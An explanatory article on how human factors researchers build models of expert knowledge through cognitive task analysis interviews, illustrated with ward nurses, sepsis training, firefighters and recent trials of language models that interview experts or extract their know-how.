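# How human factors research uses models of expert knowledge to design AI-supported work

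## What a model of expert knowledge is

Human factors and ergonomics is the discipline of fitting work, tools and systems to the people who use them. Its researchers study how people read displays, respond to alarms, share tasks with colleagues and machines, get tired and make mistakes. They use the findings to design equipment, software, training and jobs. Part of the field deals with the body, including physical concerns such as the height of a workbench or the weight of a load. Another part, called cognitive ergonomics or cognitive engineering, deals with attention, memory, judgement and decision-making.

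Researchers in that second area have spent about half a century writing down what skilled people know about their work, so that designers can use it. Such a description is a model of expert knowledge. Designers have drawn on these models for control-room displays, training courses and decision aids, which are software that gives information, warnings, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. The models now matter for AI too, because a person who oversees an AI system has to know enough to tell when its output is wrong.

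### Operators and experts

In human factors research, an operator is the person who does or supervises the work, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, plant technician or nurse. A nurse on a general hospital ward, for example, may be responsible for several patients overnight. Most will recover without incident, but one may develop a serious infection or start to bleed internally. The nurse has to notice this early and call for help, in many hospitals from a rapid response team that brings intensive-care skills to the ward. At first the nurse does this alone, with a monitor and a chart. Later the hospital installs an AI that predicts emergencies from patient records, and the nurse also has to interpret its warnings.

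Such a nurse notices more than the chart records. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes ward nurses worry about a patient. They grouped the 170 descriptions they found into 37 signs under ten headings. Some signs are ordinary measurements, such as a rising breathing rate. Others would not show on a monitor, such as a patient looking a little paler than before, repeatedly pressing the buzzer, or having an odd look in the eyes. One heading covers nurses who knew something was wrong but could not say why. This is tacit knowledge, which experts use but cannot readily put into words. Nurses sometimes worried before any vital signs changed. Douw and colleagues collected the triggers for worry but did not count how often worried nurses were right. They also note that it was still unclear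 whether patients do better when worry alone is enough to call the team.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson defines an expert as someone who reliably performs better than others on tasks that represent the work. By this definition, years on the ward are not enough to make a nurse an expert, and neither is a good reputation. Early studies of doctors and nurses identified experts by asking colleagues to nominate them, but when researchers measured accuracy, the general physicians with the best reputations did no better than undistinguished ones. Ericsson (2008), in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, adds that accuracy in diagnosing heart sounds does not improve with years of practice after training, and that on some measures performance declines. One way to test for expertise is to film a clinical case from the doctor's point of view, stop the film at each decision,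 and ask the person watching for instructions, under normal time limits. Only one or two actions in the case can be safe, so that the answers can be judged against a standard.

Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, ran a similar test on the ward nurse's own task. They built 25 scenarios from real emergency admissions and presented them on a computerised mannequin with a vital-signs monitor. They asked 34 experienced nurses, who averaged 12 years of practice, and 63 students whether each patient was at risk of a critical event. The experienced nurses judged 73.5 per cent of the cases correctly, and the students 73.7 per cent. The experienced nurses were more confident, averaging 80 out of 100 compared with 73 for the students.

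The study's design limits what this result shows about experienced nurses. The scenarios gave only five cues (blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness), so a nurse who relies on skin colour or on a change since yesterday had little useful information. In eight of the 25 cases, the vital signs were also a poor guide to what had happened to the real patient. Still, the study does not support the assumption that twelve years on a ward make a nurse an expert. A researcher who builds a model by interviewing the most senior nurse may end up recording confident habits instead of expertise. Often there are no performance scores and researchers can identify experts only by seniority, so the quality of the model depends on whether the senior nurses really are experts.

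### Three kinds of model

A model of expert knowledge is a description of what skilled operators know, notice and do, which researchers make as a basis for design. The description is explicit, meaning that another person can read it and find fault with it. Human factors researchers build three kinds, which differ a good deal in content.

Models of how experts decide describe how they get from noticing something to acting on it. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, for example, experience gives people a stock of patterns, each containing the cues that matter, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and what people typically do. For the ward nurse, such a model might record that a patient two days after bowel surgery who is greyer than at the last round, restless and breathing a little faster looks like they are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It would also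 include the nurse's expectation that blood pressure will fall within hours, and the usual next step, which is to take a full set of measurements and call the doctor.

Models of the work itself describe the ward's purpose, the functions that must continue for a patient to live (blood has to circulate, oxygen has to reach the tissues), and the means available, from oxygen and fluids to the rapid response team. They leave out the nurse's thoughts, but they count as models of expert knowledge because they describe what an expert knows about and still hold for a case that no nurse on the ward has met before.

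Models that predict time, workload or error calculate a number from a description of a task. If one set of measurements takes five minutes and a nurse has ten patients, a round takes fifty minutes without interruptions, and hourly checks will run late as soon as two patients need help at once. Other models of this kind estimate workload (the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity) or the chance that a hurried nurse skips a step.

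### Four things that look similar

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from a rule base, a store of if-then rules that engineers collect from specialists. People confuse rule bases with models of how nurses decide because the two can hold much the same knowledge. But a computer runs the rule base to reach its own conclusion, whereas a designer reads the model to decide what to show the nurse. The model can therefore list "looks wrong" as a cue and let the nurse judge it, while a program would need a definition. A good rule base also doesn't have to be faithful to the expert. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995), a review of expertise research for people who build such systems, points out that experts have weak areas, where it may be better to support or replace them than to copy them. Models of the work and models that predict time or load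 differ even more from a rule base, since neither produces a diagnosis.

A written procedure sets out what everyone should do, expert or not. One example is the early warning score, which many wards use. In the version Yang and colleagues used, each vital sign scores up to three points, and a total above five means the patient is at risk. A model that predicts time may start from the same steps, but it adds how long each one takes and how often people miss it. A model of how nurses decide covers what they notice while the total is still three. A model of the work includes the reason for measuring breathing, which the procedure can omit.

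Operators also have their own mental models. A nurse's mental model is the nurse's understanding of how bodies, monitors and colleagues behave. Much of it is tacit, and parts of it may be false. A model of the work resembles it most, since both concern how things function, but researchers check the model of the work against physiology, equipment and staffing, so it would stay the same if every nurse on the ward misunderstood blood pressure. A model of how experts decide is a researcher's account of part of the mental model, with the researcher's own errors added. Researchers can predict how long a round takes with almost no reference to the mental model.

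The confusion that matters most today is between models of expert knowledge and machine-learning models trained on what experts do. CONCERN, an early warning system for American hospitals, is an example of the second kind. According to its trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the software treats patterns in nurses' record-keeping as signs that they are watching a patient more closely, and predicts deterioration from them. If a nurse adds a comment because the patient has turned grey, the software can count the comment, but training cannot recover the patient's colour if nobody wrote it down. The software produces a risk estimate, from which a designer could not learn what the nurse saw, what the ward is for or how long a round takes.

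The boundary between a model of expert knowledge and a trained predictor is not perfectly sharp. CONCERN is based on the idea, set out as a framework in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, that worried nurses use the patient record differently before the patient's physiology changes. That is a readable claim about experts, and it guided the choice of data, so the project contains a small model of expert knowledge as well as a trained predictor. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) calculated from each nurse's risk judgements how much weight that nurse gave to each piece of information. The weights come from fitting a formula to decisions, much as in machine learning, but a designer can read them and see which vital signs a nurse relies on. They amount to a limited model of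 how nurses decide.

### Describing, prescribing and stating constraints

Models of work also differ in what they represent. A researcher who follows the ward nurse for a week and writes down what happens produces a descriptive model. It will include the clever things the nurse does, but also workarounds, such as writing numbers on a paper towel because the computer is at the far end of the corridor. A designer who treats the description as a specification may build an electronic version of the workaround and leave the problem that caused it unsolved.

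A prescriptive (or normative) analysis specifies how people should do the work. For example, staff should take measurements every four hours, add up the score, and call the team if it is above five. Staff can learn such an analysis quickly, and managers can check it. It fails in cases its writers did not foresee, such as a patient who is bleeding internally but has a score of three.

The remaining option is to state the constraints on the work without specifying a sequence of actions. The nurse cannot be at two bedsides at once, certain drugs need a doctor's order, the team takes some minutes to arrive, and a brain survives only minutes without oxygen. Many sequences of action satisfy these constraints. Analysts who use cognitive work analysis, the best-known method of this type, identify such constraints and call the approach formative. *Cognitive work analysis across system life cycle*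 reports its proponents' claim that the resulting designs are particularly useful when people have to adapt to situations nobody anticipated. However, a designer cannot tell from a list of constraints where the nurse will look first.

The three kinds of model match this distinction only roughly. Models of how experts decide are descriptive, and models of the work itself specify constraints. Models that predict time or load are usually partly prescriptive because they assume that the operator follows a set method, so their predictions can be wrong for a nurse who does the round in a different order.

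### Where the models came from

For much of the twentieth century, people who analysed work observed physical movements, which was reasonable when most work was manual. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes how machines then took over the physical, repetitive tasks and left people with the ones that needed thought. An observer could record that a ward nurse stood at the foot of a bed for ten seconds and walked on, but would miss what the nurse was thinking. In the 1970s researchers began to use the term "cognitive task analysis" for a family of interview and observation methods that identify the knowledge and judgements a task requires.

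In Denmark the problem came up in work on nuclear reactors. Jens Rasmussen worked in the electronics group at Risø, the national laboratory for nuclear energy, where reliability had been a matter of instruments and components. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) reconstructs the reasoning that led him to consider the people in the control room. Designers cannot foresee every combination of rare faults, and it may cost too much to install equipment against each one they do foresee. A plant therefore needs someone who can improvise, but that person can also do unpredictable harm. Rasmussen and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system" in a 1976 report.

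Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, lists among the group's projects a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of professionals who repaired electronics and ran a conventional power plant, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. Rasmussen also read widely outside engineering. Kant traces part of his resulting picture of the operator to a 1794 French book in which Xavier de Maistre's soul wanders off in thought while his body, the "beast", keeps making toast and burns its hand on the hot tongs. By 1983 Rasmussen had distinguished three ways of guiding action: following a practised routine, applying a stored rule, and reasoning from an understanding of the system.

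That September, 23 researchers met at Bellagio in Italy to discuss human error. Van der Veer, Parlangeli and Mulvenna (2025), in *History, present, and future of cognitive ergonomics in Europe*, treat the meeting as a turning point, and recall that the American researcher David Woods argued there for tracing errors to the designs that had induced them. The same year, Woods and Erik Hollnagel proposed that designers treat people and machines as one joint cognitive system.

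Builders of expert systems had run into the same difficulty. Their programs needed large numbers of rules, but the specialists who were supposed to supply them could solve a problem far more easily than they could explain how they did it. Getting this knowledge from specialists became the slow and expensive part of many projects. The difficulty also gave computer scientists a reason to read psychologists' work on expertise, and Bolger's review is part of that exchange between the two fields.

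Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly compared people's choices, usually in the laboratory, with those that probability theory and economics recommend, and then designed aids to bring the two closer. A typical aid asked the user to list the options, score each on the same criteria and choose the one with the highest score. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, says that these tools did not improve decisions and that people in the field found them cumbersome and didn't use them. Klein was a leader of a rival school, so he was not a neutral judge, but the American armed forces were dissatisfied too. The Army Research Institute started a programme in 1985 to make decision research more useful in practice. The Navy took an interest after 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker.

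The Army institute then paid for a workshop, which Klein's company organised in Dayton, Ohio, from 25 to 27 September 1989. More than 30 people came, including Rasmussen and Woods, from fields as varied as weather forecasting, medicine and nuclear plant control. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that followed, named the subject naturalistic decision making and defined it by four features: conditions that keep changing, reactions in real time, ill-defined goals and tasks, and knowledgeable people. Its opening chapter argues for this approach using the example of a fire in an apartment building. The commander sends crews in to fight the fire from above, sees smoke pour from the eaves, realises that the fire has climbed the laundry chute, and switches everyone to searching for residents. The commander mostly worked out what was happening, although the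 episode could be rewritten as a choice from a fixed list of options.

One participant, Raanan Lipshitz, counted nine models of such decision making that researchers had developed in parallel, including Rasmussen's and Klein's. Klein recalls that the researchers had all concluded separately that experienced people judge a situation by its similarity to earlier ones and seldom compare options. The agreement is impressive, but perhaps less so than nine independent discoveries would be, since Militello, who joined Klein's company two years later, describes the meeting as one of like-minded researchers.

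## How knowledge is drawn from experts

Most models of how experts decide begin with interviews, because observation alone misses what the expert is thinking. Asked a general question such as "how do you spot a patient who is getting worse?", a nurse may give a textbook answer about breathing rates and blood pressure. Researchers who use cognitive task analysis therefore ask about particular patients, fires or flights, and keep asking for detail after the expert's first brief account. Their two most common methods are the critical decision method, a long interview about one difficult incident, and applied cognitive task analysis, a set of shorter interviews that people with no background in psychology can learn to conduct.

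### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s from an older kind of interview, in which people described what they had done in a particular event. The newer interview concentrates on what the person noticed, how they interpreted it and what else they considered doing. It can take two hours, because the interviewer goes through the same incident several times. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe four passes in *Cognitive Task Analysis*.

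In the first pass, the expert chooses an incident and tells the story from beginning to end. The expert's own decisions must have affected the outcome. An interviewer might ask the ward nurse, "Can you think of a night when you were worried about a patient and it was hard to know what to do?" The interviewer interrupts only to bring the nurse back to the incident, and finishes by asking what happened just before and after it. The nurse might describe a man two days after bowel surgery who looked greyer at two in the morning than at midnight, and who went to intensive care at five.

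The interviewer then retells the story from notes and asks the nurse to correct it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points, sometimes on sticky notes so they can reorder them. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out the scenes it would need. The nurse's timeline might show the midnight round, the change of colour at two, a call to a junior doctor who advised waiting, and a second call at four. The most useful material probably lies in the two hours between the calls.

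The third pass goes back to each turning point with prepared questions, called probes. They cover the cues that were present or missing, what the cues meant, what the expert expected to happen next, what goals and actions they considered, and what they were unsure about. For the moment at two o'clock, the interviewer might ask:

- "What did you see when you reached the bed?"
- "What was different from midnight?"
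- "Was there anything you expected to find and didn't?"
- "What did you think would happen in the next hour?"
- "What else did you think of doing?"

A nurse who first said "he just looked wrong" may later remember that the patient had stopped complaining about his pain. A designer can use that detail, for example by giving nurses a quick way to record it.

In the last pass, the interviewers ask what-if questions. In a study of referrals to intensive care that Brown and colleagues describe, they asked hospital consultants how a novice might have acted, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. An interviewer might ask the ward nurse, "If his blood pressure had already fallen, would you still have called the junior doctor first?" The answers help to identify which cues affected the decision. However, the nurse is speculating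 about events that did not happen, so these answers deserve less trust than those about what the nurse saw.

The interviewer has to learn enough about the work to follow the expert's story and recognize when a detail is odd. But a core assumption of the method, according to Brown and colleagues, is that the interviewer does not judge whether the expert's choice was valid. Even a skilled interviewer will therefore record a mistaken belief about sepsis as carefully as a correct one, so somebody else has to find the mistake.

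### Applied cognitive task analysis

In the 1990s the United States Navy wanted its own instructors and course designers to be able to interview experts without a long apprenticeship at a research company. Militello led a team that worked on this for two and a half years. The team listed what new interviewers found hardest, including getting an expert to describe a good incident, establishing a clear timeline and handling pages of notes, and designed a method to address these difficulties. Militello and her colleague Robert Hutton published the method in 1998. It has three parts, which researchers can use together or separately.

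The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The interviewer asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps and to say which of them require difficult thinking. A ward nurse might list taking handover, doing the round, deciding who needs closer watching, calling for help and briefing the team that arrives. If the nurse says the hard steps are deciding who needs closer watching and calling for help, the interviewer knows to spend the remaining time on those two.

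The knowledge audit replaces the single long incident with several short examples. Each question concerns one aspect of expertise that earlier research had identified, and Militello's team removed the scientific jargon so that people in any job could answer. Questions for the ward nurse could look like this:

| Aspect of expertise | Sample question for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing and predicting | "Have you ever walked up to a bed and known how the patient had got into that state and where it was heading?" |
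| Perceptual skill | "Can you think of a change in a patient that you noticed and others missed?" |
| Tricks of the trade | "How do you keep an eye on ten patients without going to each bed every time?" |
| Improvising | "When did you last have to depart from the usual routine to get help quickly?" |
| Noticing anomalies | "When did a patient's chart look fine but something didn't fit?" |
| Knowing the equipment's limits | "Has a monitor ever shown you a number that you didn't believe?" |

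After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the nurse used and what makes this part of the job difficult. The notes go into a grid on a whiteboard that both can see, which saves much of the analysis afterwards.

In the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies the incident. The nurse works through a case on paper or in a simulator and then names its main events. For each event the interviewer asks what the nurse thought was happening, which cues mattered and what a less experienced nurse might get wrong. Nurses don't have to recall a past incident, and several can respond to the same patient, so their answers are easier to compare. However, the case contains only the cues its designer thought to include. An interviewer using a mannequin with five vital signs, like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would not learn how nurses use skin colour.

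Brown and colleagues recommend the critical decision method for studying decisions, and applied cognitive task analysis when the researcher has little time or wants a broader list of the skills a job needs. Researchers also combine the two. For *Designing for implementation* (2026), Montesanti, Bradley and colleagues interviewed nine trauma staff at two hospitals in Edmonton, Canada, about how they identify patients whose partners have injured them. They used applied cognitive task analysis to map the ordinary workflow, and critical decision probes such as "What cues were you looking for?" to examine particular cases. They cite a guideline that such work needs at least three to five experts. A group that small can produce a useful list of cues, but it can't show how many nurses use each one.

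### The Cincinnati sepsis project

*Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (Patterson, Militello and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used interviews to design training for resident physicians (doctors in specialist training). Residents were working shorter hours and so saw fewer critically ill children. The team wanted to find out what experienced physicians notice in early sepsis, so that residents could practise noticing it. Militello taught the hospital's clinicians and behavioural researchers to conduct the interviews, and read their transcripts to coach them.

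The team interviewed four first-year trainees, four senior residents and six faculty members, who counted as the experts. Each physician recalled a child who was suspected of having sepsis or was later found to have it. The 14 interviews covered 23 incidents. For each incident, at least two analysts separately read the account and extracted the cues, then agreed on a list.

The physicians judged one cue, capillary refill, in different ways. To test it, a physician presses on the skin and watches how quickly the colour returns, which shows how well blood is reaching the hands and feet. The analysts therefore made a separate list of every cue the interviewees had mentioned in assessing circulation there. A checklist that said only "check capillary refill" would have left out the skilled judgement involved.

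The hospital's simulation staff then built six scenarios from the incidents. Five involved sepsis, including a "garden path" case that looked like simple fluid loss until further signs appeared. In the sixth, the child had an abnormally fast heart rhythm that a physician could easily mistake for sepsis. Ordinary mannequins lacked several of the cues from the interviews, so the team wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice, disguised the instructor's voice to sound like a child of the right age, and showed videos of skin changes for the trainees to interpret. Because several incidents described in the interviews had begun with faint signs that slowly got worse, the scenarios started earlier in the illness than sepsis training usually does.

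Geis and colleagues (2018), in *A Validation Argument for a Simulation Based Training Course*, tested the scenarios on 18 physicians, six each at novice, intermediate and expert level. Each physician went through three sepsis simulations, plus one without sepsis so that the right answer would not always be the same. The physicians recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 sepsis simulations, or 35 per cent. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with experts doing no better than novices, or even worse. Physicians who recognised sepsis tended to receive higher overall ratings for managing it (estimate 4.1, interval 1.7 to 10.0), though the link with a checklist of treatment steps was uncertain (estimate 1.8, interval 0.9 to 3.6).

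Supporters of the method have overstated what this study shows. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a promotional report from the association of naturalistic decision making researchers, calls it "compelling evidence" that experienced physicians were more likely to recognise sepsis in the scenarios. With six people in each group, the study was unlikely to settle that question. It also did not test whether the training works, because it compared physicians with different levels of experience rather than trained physicians with untrained ones.

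The evidence that the training helped is informal. By the end of 2022 the hospital was running the sepsis scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and faculty said that residents had become better at recognising sepsis. Staff in units that residents did not cover, where nobody had received the training, had recently missed a series of cases. Militello calls this a natural experiment but grants that nobody can be certain. Those units also had different patients and staff, and the account comes from Gary Geis, who helped run the project. Still, a busy hospital kept using the scenarios for years, which suggests that its physicians found them realistic.

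Other hospitals have adopted the approach for nurses. In *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026), researchers used critical decision interviews to model how staff recognise sepsis and wrote simulation scenarios for nursing students from the results. To decide what the course should contain, they then ran a Delphi study, in which specialists answer questions over several rounds until they largely agree.

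### How far to trust the interviews

In studies that Militello summarises, interviewees described their incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. Analysts who worked separately on the same material also reached similar results. This suggests that the procedure gives consistent results, but consistent accounts can still be inaccurate, especially when interviewees have learned how the incident ended.

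To find out whether the content is right, Beth Crandall and her colleagues interviewed neonatal nurses, who care for newborn babies. A separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, specific and useful. The findings also included aspects of nursing expertise that existing training materials lacked, which is more impressive because it means the interviews revealed something new. Agreement among nurses is weaker evidence, because colleagues can share a mistaken belief. A harder test would compare the cues the nurses described with laboratory results, to see whether babies with those signs had infections more often.

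The 1998 evaluation of the applied method tested whether beginners could use it. Militello recruited psychology graduate students who knew nothing about cognitive task analysis and gave them a six-hour workshop. Twelve then interviewed firefighters, and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. Cognitive psychologists and specialists in the two jobs rated the students' materials without knowing each student's interview group. Militello reports that the students obtained relevant, accurate information about thinking and turned it into training materials. In her summary, she gives no scores and does not say how much better these students did than they would have with an ordinary interview.

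The best numerical evidence for cognitive task analysis comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies, which found that training based on this method had an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in such a course would do better than about four in five trainees in the comparison courses, which is a large effect for education. But course designers who take the trouble to interview experts may also write clearer lessons and better exercises, and an average over whole courses cannot separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of the experts' knowledge.

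### What people cannot report

The main objection to all these interviews is that people have limited access to their own thinking. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". A nurse may recognise a sick patient as easily as a familiar face, and find it just as hard to explain how.

People can also be wrong about their reasons without noticing. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in 1977, partly from an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. A nurse who says "it was his colour" could be making the same mistake. Perhaps the smell of the room or a colleague's expression had worried the nurse, and colour is the reason that nurses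 learn to give.

Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, applied the problem to human factors in 1979. She argued that people who describe their thinking may produce the description through a separate process, which can distort it, and that researchers cannot check for this because they cannot observe the thinking directly. She thought verbal reports could still be useful for practical purposes where the distortion is small, and her paper discussed how to keep it small.

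Defenders of the critical decision method reply that the type of question matters. Militello argues that experts give accurate and detailed accounts of events they lived through, including things they would struggle to put into words unaided. She draws this from practice and does not measure it. The closest measurement comes from surgery. Richard Clark and colleagues reported in 2012 that trauma surgeons who described an emergency procedure unaided from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the decisions it requires. One surgeon who went through a cognitive task analysis interview gave a much fuller account. The comparison relies on a single interviewed surgeon, and the interview was about a procedure rather than a remembered incident, but the size of the gap suggests that experts leave out a good deal that they could say if asked.

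Experts leave things out for two reasons. Some things seem too obvious to mention. An engineer quoted in NDMA's report says this of seeing the big picture and of tricks of the trade. Good questions can recover this kind of knowledge. Other things influence experts without their knowing, and more questions may only produce a more confident guess. To find these influences, researchers need to study behaviour. They can change one cue in a simulated case and see whether a nurse's judgement changes, or calculate the weight of each cue from many judgements, as Yang and Thompson did. Interviews are still the natural place to start, since somebody has to suggest which cues to vary.

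### Language models as experts and as interviewers

Interviews take a lot of skilled labour, and researchers have begun to ask whether large language models could do part of it. A model could act as either the interviewer or the expert.

van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025), in *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, put the model in the expert's chair. They interviewed two human experts and ChatGPT about a fantasy role-playing game, with questions based on applied cognitive task analysis. Then they turned the answers into ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. Some of the maps were the work of people and some of the model. Interviewing ChatGPT took less time and gave more orderly material, but the maps that ChatGPT made left out a lot of information that people had captured. The researchers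 recommend using the model in place of the expert, and people to build the map.

The evidence for that advice is weak. A journal rejected the paper, and its reviewers objected to the small number of experts, the single subject and the lack of any clear check on whether the model's answers were correct. A more basic problem is that a language model draws on what people have written. It can describe a popular game because players have written a great deal about it, and it can repeat what nursing textbooks say about sepsis, but the purpose of interviewing the ward nurse is to learn what the textbooks leave out.

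Other researchers have used the model as the interviewer, which fits the problem better because the knowledge still comes from a person. In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento (2026) built a system in which one language model asks the questions, a second writes up the answers, and a third looks for gaps and suggests what to ask next. They tried it on 12 employees of their own consulting company who had to write reports on their projects. Sessions averaged 94 minutes, whereas a report had previously taken four to five hours. The finished reports scored 6.84 out of 10, compared with an average of 6.47 for reports that a senior employee had classed as high quality. However, the language model that wrote the reports also scored them, so the scores may be biased towards its own style.

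The employees found the questions relevant but sometimes repetitive, and they had to proofread the report because the system occasionally made things up. They were least satisfied with the section about the tasks they had performed, which was the part of the report closest to know-how. They rated it 5.4 out of 10, and seven of the 12 locked it to make the system move on. A human interviewer would probably have noticed their impatience and changed the question.

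Roudiere and Lento also summarise two earlier trials. In one, experts liked being interviewed by a chatbot, but its summaries had gaps and some invented content. In the other, a chatbot that collected software requirements in 33 simulated interviews made about as many errors as trained human interviewers and found roughly 70 per cent of the requirements it was supposed to find. It also missed non-verbal cues, which matter for a method that depends on noticing when an expert hesitates. None of these trials involved a difficult incident in safety-critical work, and most used models much weaker than today's, so it is unclear how well a current model would conduct a critical decision interview with a nurse.

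### Inferring know-how from recorded work

A language model might also avoid the problem of self-report by studying what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They started with a collection of 700 online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert tutors had later written the replies they would have given instead. The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and drawn up a three-step account of how they choose a reply. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy from a list and identifies the intention behind it.

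Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process, which it listed as eight steps. They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five conditions, with 100 people in each before exclusions. Each person saw three worked examples and then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o rated every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices' average rating fell below that of the experts who had answered the same children.

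| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap behind experts, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Steps that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| The experts' own three-step account | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
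| Steps that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Novices who used the unrestricted steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts than novices who used the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its replies scored 0.25 points higher with the model's steps than with the experts' account, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. Cho and colleagues got broadly the same pattern when they repeated this second test with two newer Claude models. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote steps that worked less well than the experts' account, so the method depends on how capable the model is.

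The model improved the experts' instructions, but the results don't show that it uncovered tacit knowledge. Cho and colleagues take them as support for Polanyi, arguing that the experts knew more than they had managed to say and that the model found this knowledge in their behaviour. But most of the novices' advantage was in how caring their replies were, where the difference was 0.82 points. There was no clear difference in usefulness between the two groups. The second step in the model is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies from novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' own account already included "Encourage the student", as one option in a long list. The model made this advice more prominent and easier to follow.

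In a further test, Cho and colleagues replaced the model's steps with general teaching tips from two university websites and had GPT-4o write replies again. The overall scores were not clearly different. But the model's steps produced more useful replies than the general tips, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the model had probably learned something specific to mathematics from the conversations.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 replies. Their rankings matched the model's fairly well for caring (correlation 0.79) but only moderately for usefulness (0.54). The model's ratings are therefore less dependable for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Nobody measured whether the children learned anything.

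This approach is harder to apply to ward nursing than to tutoring. The text of an online lesson contains nearly everything the tutor saw and did, and Cho and colleagues note that tutoring expertise is relatively easy to observe. Patient records often leave out what the nurse saw, as with CONCERN, so a model trained on thousands of them could predict when nurses call for help without capturing their reasons. An online tutor also has the child's mistake on the screen, whereas a nurse has to notice that something is wrong with a patient among many who are fine. A persuasive but false rule about sepsis could also kill a patient, while a poor tutoring reply wastes a few minutes of a child's time.

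Hospitals could still use the two approaches together. A model could search the records for nights when a nurse called for help before the vital signs changed, and an interviewer could then ask that nurse what had happened, including any cues that nobody had written down. The nurse would be recalling a real incident, chosen because of what the nurse did rather than because it made a good story. The hospital could then check those cues against what later happened to other patients.

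## How experts recognise situations, and when their judgement can be trusted

Klein and his colleagues used interviews like these to develop the recognition-primed decision model, a general account of how experienced people decide when time is short. The model began with a study of fire commanders in the 1980s. In this model, the expert recognises the type of situation, thinks of one workable action and checks it by imagining the result. This explains how a nurse can act within seconds, but not how often such decisions are right. Other psychologists have shown over decades of research that experienced professionals often predict no better than a simple formula.

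### Recognising, checking and imagining

In their 1993 book, Klein and colleagues use the fire in the laundry chute to show how the model works. When the commander saw flames in the basement but no smoke outside, he recognised a fire that had just started and was climbing a vertical shaft. Recognition gave him four things:

- the cues that mattered, above all how far up the shaft the fire had got
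- expectancies about what would happen next, in this case that his crews could get above the fire in time
- a plausible goal, which was to put the fire out before it spread
- a typical action, which was to send hoses to the first and second floors.

Expectancies let experts check whether they have recognised a situation correctly. When the commander saw smoke coming from the eaves, he realised that his expectancies were wrong. He changed his goal to rescue, and the front staircase, which he had paid little attention to, became the main escape route.

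Experts sometimes notice that a situation doesn't match their expectations before they know why. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute because the real source was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which went together in the fires he knew.

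Once a typical action comes to mind, the expert may imagine carrying it out. The expert goes ahead if the action seems to work, changes it if it nearly works, and tries the next most typical action if it fails. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), which comes from Klein's group, notes that experts don't always need this step but often take it to make sure they haven't forgotten anything.

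One commander in the 1988 study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a motorway bridge and was hanging across the supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and sent for it. This took less than a minute, and he judged each option on its own without comparing it with the others.

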